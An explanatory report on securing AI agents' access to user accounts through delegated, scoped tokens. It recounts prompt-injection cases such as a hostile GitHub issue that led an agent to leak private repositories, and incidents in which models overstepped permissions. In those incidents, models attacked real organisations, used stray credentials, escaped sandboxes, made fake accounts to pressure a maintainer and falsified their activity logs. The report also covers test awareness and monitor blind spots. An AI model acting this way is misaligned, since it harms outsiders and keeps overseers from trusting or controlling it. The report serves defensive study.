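The security firm Invariant Labs showed how an agent could expose a programmer's private work on GitHub. In Ganesan's summary, someone posts a hostile issue (a public comment or bug report) in a public project. The programmer's agent reads it, opens the programmer's private projects and publishes their contents.

The attacker neither obtains nor needs the programmer's token. Ganesan attributes the attack to one broad token that covered every project the user could reach. A vault would not have prevented this, because the agent was using the token as GitHub allowed. A token limited to the single public project would have kept the private ones out of reach. Ganesan also describes a 2026 attack that used the title of a proposed code change to hijack several coding agents and make them leak secrets, so the underlying weakness remained after the first warning.

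In the "s1ngularity" attack, criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a set of software packages that programmers use to build their projects. The packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to Ganesan, who cites GitGuardian's analysis. They also searched for secrets using AI tools that the victims had already installed.

The attackers stole credentials on a large scale, about two per machine. They could do this because any program running on those machines could read the tokens and keys stored there. Keeping secrets out of ordinary files would have helped a great deal here, though it would have made no difference in the GitHub case. Changing the AI model would not have been enough, since the malicious packages could read the files without it.

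Companies put Drift, a chat agent, on their websites to talk to customers. To share information with the companies' other systems, Drift held OAuth tokens for their accounts, including those at Salesforce, which stores customer records. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts.

The thieves had tokens that served as proof of a completed login, so they did not have to trick the chat agent or guess a password. Even a company with strict login rules for its own staff could still have lost data. The tokens stored at a single supplier gave access to accounts at many businesses. Any supplier that keeps usable tokens for its customers carries this risk, even if its agent resists every injected instruction.

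### How small risks add up

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers hijack consumer agents, so the following numbers are assumptions. Suppose each task carries a 0.1% chance of a hijack and Ana gives her agent 200 tasks, or about four a week for a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

The 0.1% risk per task depends on how often an agent meets an attack and how often the attack works. At the 86% success rate in *LoginTrap*, one task in 860 would have to lead to a hostile page to produce that risk. At the 0.2% that Anthropic reports for a single attempt on Opus 5, half of all tasks would have to contain an attack. A user with a well-defended agent therefore probably faces a smaller risk. If it is 0.01% per task, the chance of a successful attack over 200 tasks falls to 2%.

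Assuming that attempts are independent is also a simplification, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If each of 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.969^15, or 38%. The measured figure was 20%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3%, and the measured figure was 2%. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Ana's risk may also be uneven, with most of it coming from one badly moderated site that she visits every week.

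The damage from a hijack depends on what the agent holds. For example, a hijacker with Ana's airline password could steal her air miles and charge tickets to her saved card, taking, say, $4,000 in total. If the agent held only a single-use permission from the airline to change one booking, for no more than $300, the hijacker could do no more than make that change.

| | Reusable password | One-task permission capped at $300 |
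|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hijack in 200 tasks | 18% | 18% |
| Most that one hijack can cost | $4,000 | $300 |
| When the attacker's access ends | When Ana notices and secures the account | When the task ends |
| Average loss over 200 tasks, at most | About $725 | $60 |

The password figure is 18.1% of $4,000. It counts only one loss because the first theft could take everything. The permission figure is 200 tasks times 0.1% times $300. Neither figure includes the passport details in Ana's account, which the password exposes but a permission for one booking doesn't have to.

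The permission doesn't make the agent harder to fool, and an attacker could still waste the $300 or ruin the trip. The cap also works only if the airline or card company enforces it. If the cap exists only in Ana's instructions, a hijacked agent can ignore it.

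## When an agent oversteps without any attacker

A spending limit that exists only in Ana's instructions can fail even if nobody attacks her agent. Suppose she allowed $300, but switching to the cheapest later flight costs $340. A careful travel clerk would call her and ask. An agent could go wrong here in three ways, and a limit that stops one may not stop another.

The agent might misread Ana's permission, for example by assuming that her $300 limit excludes taxes and fees. It might understand the limit but finish the job with another credential, such as the login to her employer's travel account, which it found in her mailbox while looking for the airline's code. Or it might pursue an aim she would reject, for example by copying her session cookie to get back into the account later. Tests and incidents in 2026 produced much evidence of misread permissions and borrowed credentials, but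 almost none of agents pursuing their own aims.

### Misreading the permission

Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits.

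During one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. Over four runs, it attacked the company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

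An agent with Ana's airline login might make this kind of mistake and move her mother's booking, which is in the same account under the same surname. Clearer instructions help, and including a booking reference would probably prevent the mistake. If the airline restricts the agent's permission to one booking, her mother's is protected even when Ana forgets to be clear. A vault wouldn't help, since it protects only the password.

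### Using any credential within reach

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to buy the number using credentials for online payment services. When that failed, it found another way to proceed and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In replays of the incident, stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

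Ana's mailbox, files and browser probably contain many credentials that she never meant to lend. The NIST specialists Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may find "orphaned credentials", which nobody looks after any more. The best protection is to keep all these credentials out of the agent's reach, which is another reason to give it its own browser profile and mailbox.

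Anthropic tested for this fault in November 2026 by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate an agent) and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports rates of 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. A 3% rate would be alarming for an agent with a bank password, but a well-built sandbox would not give agents the opening these had.

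An agent that finds no useful credential may create one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. They occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models did not overstep in their combined 44 runs.

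In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left instructions for reusing the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them.

The conditions were unusual. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake.

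Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in simulation to test whether telling the model that the maintainer was a real person would have helped. They edited the summary that the model relies on to remember a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every run, although it usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

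An explicit ban therefore worked much better than information alone, but it still failed 12% of the time. Users normally put a ban in their instructions, and a model may follow those more closely than its own summary. The gap between answers and actions is harder to dismiss because five other models showed it too, so Ana would learn little by asking her agent whether it will respect the $300 limit.

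An agent may also get in without a credential. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes an OpenAI email saying that the agent had needed no private account or password, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the same provisional view about personal information in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

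That agent impersonated nobody, so no decision about passwords could have prevented the breach. The case is relevant to Ana because the agent's task, research into medical spending, is ordinary work. By contrast, Anthropic considers the faults in its own four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, the OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the breach is weak evidence about the products people can use.

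### Pursuing aims the user would reject

An agent with aims of its own would be the hardest to contain, because it could behave well until it held something worth misusing and then hide what it had done. With Ana's login, it could take over her account in the same ways a hijacker could.

None of the investigations found such an agent. Anthropic saw no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for believing its target was simulated, and that these reasons always favoured carrying on. They think the most likely cause is a drive to complete tasks, though they say this is difficult to analyse. UK AISI also saw the agent edit its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious change. The agent was still trying to solve the exercise, but Ana couldn't rely on a falsified record,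 whatever the agent's purpose.

While monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found one kind of overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and judged that these cases also served the user's task. A completion is one response from the model, and an errand takes many. If changing Ana's flight takes 30 completions, the model would overstep in this way in fewer than 0.3% of such errands. The true rate may be far lower, but this limit doesn't rule out a risk as large as the 0.1% chance of a hijack assumed earlier.

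Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Misalignment is a conflict between what a model does or aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a serious gap in the evidence against hidden aims, because a model that had them would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

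Instructions do little to restrain such an agent, and its account of its work may be false. A narrow permission enforced by the airline would still cap the loss, as it does with a hijacked agent.

### How much the falling rates show

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a simulated exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits. With the sandbox tests, these give three sets of rates for Claude models.

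| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic's exercise: took a severely harmful action | Weakened sandbox: used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | – | – | 3.1% |

The percentages fall sharply in all three exercises after Mythos 5. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 score 1% or less in one exercise and about 30% in another, so applying any of these percentages to airline accounts would be a mistake.

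OpenAI's models moved in the other direction in UK AISI's scenarios, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because, according to its recorded reasoning, the model held back mostly due to practical obstacles, which a more capable model may overcome. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated.

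The improvement in Claude models may be partly due to test awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures from a different set of tests, in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

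Some of Mythos 5.2's improvement is probably real, unless it suspected a test much more often in the sandbox than in the tests cheema cites. As a rough calculation, suppose it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise overstepped as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of scenarios. If it suspected a test 43% of the time, it would have overstepped in 22% of sandbox scenarios. To get down to 3.1%, it would have had to suspect a test in 92% of them. A rate about that high is possible, since GPT-6 Astra suspected a test 89% of the time.

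None of these studies measures how often a consumer agent misuses a password its user entrusted to it. The closest thing to a base rate for serious incidents is Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Claude reviewed the roughly 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, at least in development work. But Anthropic was not looking for anything as small as a $40 overcharge, and an earlier, narrower search had missed an incident.

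### One model with many people's credentials

A dishonest human assistant can rob only the few households that employ them, but one AI model may serve millions, and every copy has the same faults.

If a million households each had a human assistant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing in a given year, about 1,000 households would lose money each year. If the assistants acted independently, the number would almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. If all the households instead used the same agent, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that made it misuse every credential it held, the average would still be 1,000 households a year. But all million households would lose money in the same year, about once every 1,000 years on average, with no losses in the other years.

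Ana's risk is the same in both cases. The difference matters to banks, card companies and airlines, which can refund 1,000 customers over a year but might not be able to refund a million at once. A real fault would probably affect only some users, such as those whose airline had just redesigned its payment page. But a change of model can change the behavior of a great many agents on the same day, and the difference between the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows how large that change can be.

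Agents can also draw one another into overstepping. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation can control.

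A good reply to the argument from scale is that a company can record everything an agent does, restrict it in ways no employee would accept, and withdraw it from every household at once. UK AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. No employer could read 481 million records of past work to check whether other assistants had done the same thing. A repair also reaches every copy of an agent, whereas sacking an employee who steals doesn't stop another from stealing.

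The reply depends on somebody noticing, though, and the record on that is poor. UK AISI's alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents began overstepping. According to iTnews' sources, OpenAI did not notice the days-long Hugging Face intrusion until well after others had contained it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team documented the breach within 54 days but did not email the responsible Australian agency until day 83. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the year's testing incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

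Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A monitor that instead reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A log of what the agent did is more trustworthy than the agent's explanation of why, but neither can recover money already spent or undo the copying of data.

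Withdrawing access from all agents would also hurt the people who rely on one to bank or shop. An airline that found a fault in one model might prefer to block only the agents running it, or only their payments. If those agents log in with their users' passwords, the airline can't tell which requests to block. Ana can't withdraw only the agent's access either, because she has to change her password and end every open session, including her own.

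## Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Delegated access gives the agent its own token, which Ana or the airline can cancel without affecting her login. The token can also include her $300 limit, so the airline can enforce it even if the agent ignores it.

### How Ana grants access

OAuth already supports most of this. If Ana's airline offered it to agents, the errand would start like this:

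1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the airline's login page, along with a description of the access it wants.
2. Ana logs in herself, with a passkey if the airline accepts them. The agent never receives her password or the emailed code.
3. The airline shows her what the agent wants to do, and she approves or refuses.
4. The airline issues an access token to the agent.
5. The agent sends the token with every request. The airline checks that the token is genuine, that it is still valid and that it permits the request.
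6. The token expires. Ana can cancel it sooner in her account settings, and her own login keeps working.

Ana has to do steps 2 and 3 in a browser that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise the agent could click the approval button itself, as the browser agents in *The Agent Clicks Approve* did.

The airline can also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens after the first one expires. Someone could then have an agent watch for cheaper flights while they sleep, without giving it their password. But access can continue until somebody remembers to cancel it, so the airline shouldn't issue a refresh token for a one-off errand like Ana's.

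### Inside the token

The token for Ana's errand might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.airline.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-41" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "booking_change",
      "actions": ["view", "change", "pay"],
      "identifier": "K7Q2MD",
      "max_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "300.00" }
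    }
  ],
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the user, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent. The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The airline's login server signs the whole text, so an agent that changed 300 to 3000 would invalidate the signature.

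An impersonation token for the same errand names only Ana:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.airline.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "booking_change",
      "actions": ["view", "change", "pay"],
      "identifier": "K7Q2MD",
      "max_total": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "300.00" }
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1796482800
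}
```

Both tokens have the same limits, so a hijacker could take no more money with this one than with the first. But the airline's records would not show that an agent was involved.

Under the token exchange standard, an agent requests a delegation token by submitting two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself. Jones and colleagues explain that if it submits only Ana's, delegation is impossible and the result is an impersonation token. Even when the agent submits both, the server may omit the agent from the token it issues.

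### Detailed permissions and tokens tied to a key

In the original version of OAuth, a scope is a short label such as "bookings", and the service decides what it covers. That label is too crude to express "booking K7Q2MD, up to $300". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines the structured field that appears in Ana's token as "authorization_details". Its main example is permission to transfer €123.50 to one merchant's bank account.

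A login server that follows this standard must refuse any request containing a field it doesn't recognise. So if the agent's software misspells the name of Ana's spending limit, the airline returns an error instead of issuing a token with no limit.

The format can also grant more access than intended, because a permission that lists several actions and several kinds of data allows every combination of them. Suppose the agent needs to change Ana's booking but only view her mother's. A single permission listing both actions and both bookings would let it change her mother's booking too, so the airline would have to issue two permissions.

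Each service also chooses its own fields. The "max_total" field in the sample is invented, and another airline might use a different name or have no such field. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for software to look up which permissions a service accepts. Without such a lookup, developers have to arrange to get this information privately from each service.

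Ana's token is still a bearer credential unless the airline ties it to a key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a standard way to do this. The agent creates a key pair, and the airline links the token to the public key. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that the agent then uses its private key to sign a fresh proof for every request.

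DPoP would have made tokens like those stolen from Drift useless without the matching private key. It would help less against malware like the malicious Nx packages, which could have copied a key from a file as easily as a token. A security chip can sign with the key without releasing it. Malware on the same machine might still get the chip to sign, but the thief couldn't use the key elsewhere.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

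The airline's token is proof only to services that trust the airline. A hotel that the agent contacts next has no reason to accept it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more general system based on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. It uses three credentials:

| Credential | What it contains |
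|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Ana, signed by her identity provider, as in an ordinary login today |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities, known limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check for cancellation |

Ana logs in to her identity provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. That token's references to her user token and the agent's token can be hashes, short digital fingerprints that tie the delegation to those specific tokens. Any service that trusts the provider can then check all three tokens, even if it has never dealt with Ana's agent.

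South and colleagues give a medical example of why a service may need to know about an agent's abilities. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's recorded assessment. The doctor overlooks its standard warning that some information was left out. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

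Ana's signature on a delegation token gives the parties better evidence in a dispute. The airline can produce the statement she signed, and she can show that it never covered a $340 charge. With the airline's own token, the main record of what she approved is on the airline's servers.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the system has drawbacks. Ana may have to authorise the agent separately at each service, much as people do when they set up a new email program. Her identity provider could also track which services her agents use. She could instead keep signed credentials in a digital wallet and reveal only what each service needs, but the web's existing login systems support functions such as cancellation much better.

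### From plain language to access rules

Few users will write permissions in code. They will say something like "change my flight, but don't touch Mum's". South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to serve as a security control by itself, so they use a language model only to translate it:

1. The user writes, for example, that an agent may read and edit the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial folders.
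2. The model turns this into formal rules that list the permitted folders and deny access to the financial ones.
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an attacker who fools the agent still can't open the financial folders.

South and colleagues recommend building the rules around resources, such as files, accounts and websites. Software can list these and check each attempt to use one. Tasks are harder to define. Software can enforce "only booking K7Q2MD", but "find me a sensible flight" has to remain an instruction that the agent could misunderstand.

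The translation can also go wrong. A user may miss a mistake in a long list of rules, and a prompt injection that reaches the translating model could make the rules too permissive. South and colleagues leave it to future work to study how reliably models translate, so the case for this step is based on its design and not yet on results.

A limit can also disappear after the user's instruction has been correctly translated into a formal rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The formal rule records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service rightly accepts the credential and cannot detect the missing limits. Ana would lose her $300 cap in the same way if the airline's tokens had no field for an amount.

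### Passing part of a permission to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. Ana's travel agent might use a travel company's booking agent, which in turn uses a payment agent. A token can record this chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. But Jones and colleagues specify that the entries for earlier agents are "informational only", so the airline must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

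*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permission. The permission may even widen as it passes from one agent to the next. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), token exchange has no built-in rule to stop an agent from receiving a wider permission than the agent before it had, so whether that happens depends on the server that issues the token.

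A safer system requires every permission to fit inside the one it came from. If P₁ is the set of requests that Ana's travel agent may make, P₂ the booking agent's set and P₃ the payment agent's, then P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁. For example:

| | Travel agent | Booking agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received permission from | Ana | Travel agent | Booking agent |
| Actions on booking K7Q2MD | View, change, pay | Change, pay | Pay |
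| Most it may charge | $300 | $280 | $240 |
| Expires | 15:00 | 14:30 | 14:10 |

Suppose the booking agent finds only the $340 flight and tries to give the payment agent a $340 permission. The check fails because $340 is more than the $280 limit. An expiry time of 14:45 would fail too. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a research design that enforces this rule, has each agent sign the permission it passes on. The verifier then checks every signature and every narrowing from the last agent back to the first.

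The airline's server can do the narrowing, which keeps the airline in control but means that agents must contact it at every step. *AIP* (2026) describes an alternative that dates back to macaroons, a 2014 token format that lets the holder add limits without contacting anyone. The airline starts with a secret key k and computes a tag t₀ = H(k, token ID), where H is a keyed hash, a function that is practically impossible to reverse. To add a limit, the travel agent computes t₁ = H(t₀, "at most $280") and passes on t₁ and the limit, but not t₀. The booking agent can add further limits in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because it would need t₀, which it can't work out from t₁. The airline knows k, so it can recompute the whole series of tags and check every limit.

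Either method needs a way to decide whether one permission fits inside another. This is easy for amounts and times but harder for actions, because "write" includes "read" at some services and may not at others. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary permissions, so each service must supply its own rules.

Narrowing each permission also doesn't limit total spending. The travel agent could give two booking agents $300 each. Each permission is within Ana's, but together the agents could spend $600. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with a user who wants one item and two agents that may each buy one. They propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before spending it. The system must check what is left and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the same $300.

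An agent also needs to take care when retrying a payment, because the first request may have gone through even if the airline didn't answer. The second request should carry the same reference number so that the airline can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent might respond to the delay by changing its plan, for instance by splitting the payment in two, and the airline might then not recognise the repeat.

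Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email. With both permissions, it could email a confidential document to a stranger.

### Copied agents and cancelled permissions

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that cryptography can't distinguish between copies of software that share the same credentials. Suppose the payment agent's operator restores it from a backup while the original is still running. Both copies have the token and its key, and the airline's records show them as the same agent. The copies can spend $480 between them if the airline checks each charge separately against the $240 limit, but only $240 if it keeps a running total.

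Ana can cancel the token, but that also stops the copy that was working properly. A key held in a security chip would prevent a copy on another machine from using the token.

Cancelling a permission in the middle of a task is harder. Say Ana decides at 14:05 to keep her original flight and cancels the travel agent's permission. If the other agents got their tokens through token exchange, those tokens may keep working. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, and that whether a cancellation carries over depends on how each system is built. The payment agent could therefore still charge Ana's card for five minutes, until its own token expires at 14:10. If that token lasted until 15:00, the agent could charge her card for 55 minutes after she cancelled.

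*AGENTCAP* closes this gap by checking, each time it verifies a permission, that nobody has cancelled any permission in the chain. That requires up-to-date information about every permission, which is hard to get when several companies run the agents. A single-use token also limits the damage from a late cancellation, because the token can authorize at most one payment.

Cancelling the token doesn't stop the payment once the request has reached the card company. Only the company processing the payment can stop it then. Zhou and Zhang argue that the system should count the money as possibly spent until the processing company reports what happened.

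### Where the standards stand

Tobin South, the first author of the three-credential proposal, also edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) for the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect. The paper finds that OAuth works well for agents inside one company and for consumers who connect an AI tool to their own accounts. OAuth may fall short when agents work across several organisations, continue long after the user has left, or serve several people with different permissions. The paper calls cancelling access along a chain of agents a largely unsolved problem.

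Otsuka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. They found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace a request back to the person who started it. Existing standards therefore support Ana's errand with one agent and one airline, but they don't yet support the three-agent version in a form that different companies could all rely on.

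The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two projects in April. A new working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people authorise agents to act for them. The Alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. It is starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google.

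AP2 is built on mandates, signed statements of what the user allows. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user wants to buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how to pay. Both begin as "open", containing the user's conditions, and become "closed" once there is a specific purchase.

Ana's open mandates might allow any flight the next day, for up to $300, charged to one card. If the agent finds a flight for $240 while she is asleep, it can close the mandates with that flight and price. Anyone who compared a closed mandate for $340 with the open one would see that it exceeded the $300 limit.

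Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for that comparison. It ties Ana's approval to a cryptographic key, often one protected by her device, and shows each company only the part of the approval it needs. The airline could see her conditions for the flight, and the card company could see her spending limit. The card company could then refuse a $340 charge even if the airline had ignored the limit.

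In late May 2026, the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* described this work as still in development, as NIST's specialists did in August. Meanwhile, individual engineers and researchers have published proposals for some of the missing pieces. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to name the acting agent across different types of token. That version of the draft expired on 1 November. *HDP* (2026) proposes a record of the user's approval that travels with the task and that a service can check without contacting a central server. South warns that companies may build incompatible identity systems before standards are ready, which would force developers to connect to each one separately and create several security models with different weaknesses.

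### What limits delegated access

Ana can use delegated access only if her airline supports it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, cite their earlier case study, which found that most shopping sites don't let users set limits for an agent or let the agent log in without human help. They therefore built a website that does both. The user gives each agent a high, medium or low level of trust, which in their example lets it work for two hours, one hour or five minutes respectively. To log in, the agent combines its secret key with a random number from the site and sends back the result. The site then checks each request for data against the user's settings. The website is good evidence that a shop could build such a system, but it doesn't show whether shops will choose to.

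Businesses have been slow to adopt separate identities for their own agents too. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Skverer's survey of MCP servers is further evidence of slow adoption.

An agent that clicks through the airline's ordinary website gets around all these controls, because it uses Ana's session and never presents a token of its own. South describes a proposal, Web Bot Auth, that lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can recognise the platform behind it. The airline could then tell the agent from a person, but it still wouldn't know about the $300 limit.

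A service that issues tokens also decides which permissions to offer. If the airline's only option is "manage all my bookings", Ana has to accept that or change the flight herself. The token that exposed private projects on GitHub was too broad in the same way. MCP connections can have a similar fault. Otsuka and colleagues report that an agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one.

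Narrower permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they can mean more requests for approval. South expects that people with many agents could face thousands of requests and start approving them without reading. The user can instead set a general policy once, such as a monthly budget, and let software apply it. Compared with a separate permission for each errand, this saves effort but gives the agent more room to do harm.

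Even with a well-designed token, a hijacked agent can do anything the token permits, such as moving Ana to a 5 a.m. flight and charging her $300 for it. But the attacker could not spend her air miles, move her mother's booking or change the email address on her account, and the token would stop working at 15:00.

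## Requiring the user's approval or part of the key for each use

A token with narrow limits still works for anything those limits allow until it expires. A stricter arrangement gives the agent nothing that works by itself, so each time it uses a secret it needs Ana's approval or help from someone who holds another part of the key.

### One approval for one payment

SUDP, the protocol that Yu and colleagues propose, asks the user to approve one operation and never gives the agent the secret. Suppose Ana's agent has found a flight for $240, and her card details are with a custodian, which could be a program on her computer or a hosted service. The payment would go like this:

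1. The agent proposes an operation, o: pay the airline $240 for booking K7Q2MD, once, before 15:00. It refers to the card by a name, because it has never seen the number.
2. The custodian generates a random number, r, which it will accept only once and only for a few minutes. It sends o and r to Ana's phone.
3. The phone displays o. If Ana approves with her fingerprint, the phone uses a passkey to sign β = H(label, r, H(o)).
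4. The same approval produces a key that unlocks the custodian's storage. The phone sends this key and the signature to the custodian in a form the agent can't read.
5. The custodian marks r as used, checks that o hasn't expired, recalculates β from the operation it received, and checks the signature against the result.
6. If everything matches, the custodian unlocks the card details, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

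H produces a hash, or fingerprint, of its input. The label identifies what the signature is for, so nobody can use a signature that Ana made for another purpose, such as a login, in its place.

Suppose an attacker who has hijacked the agent changes the payee after Ana approves. The altered operation, o′, has a different fingerprint, so the custodian calculates β′ = H(label, r, H(o′)). Ana's phone signed β, not β′, so the check fails. To pass it, the attacker would have to forge her signature or find two operations with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to do either. The attacker can't repeat the original payment either, because the custodian has already used up r.

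This works only if o contains everything that matters. If it listed the amount but not the payee, the attacker could change the payee without affecting the fingerprint. The phone and the custodian must also write o in exactly the same format, or they could calculate different fingerprints for the same payment.

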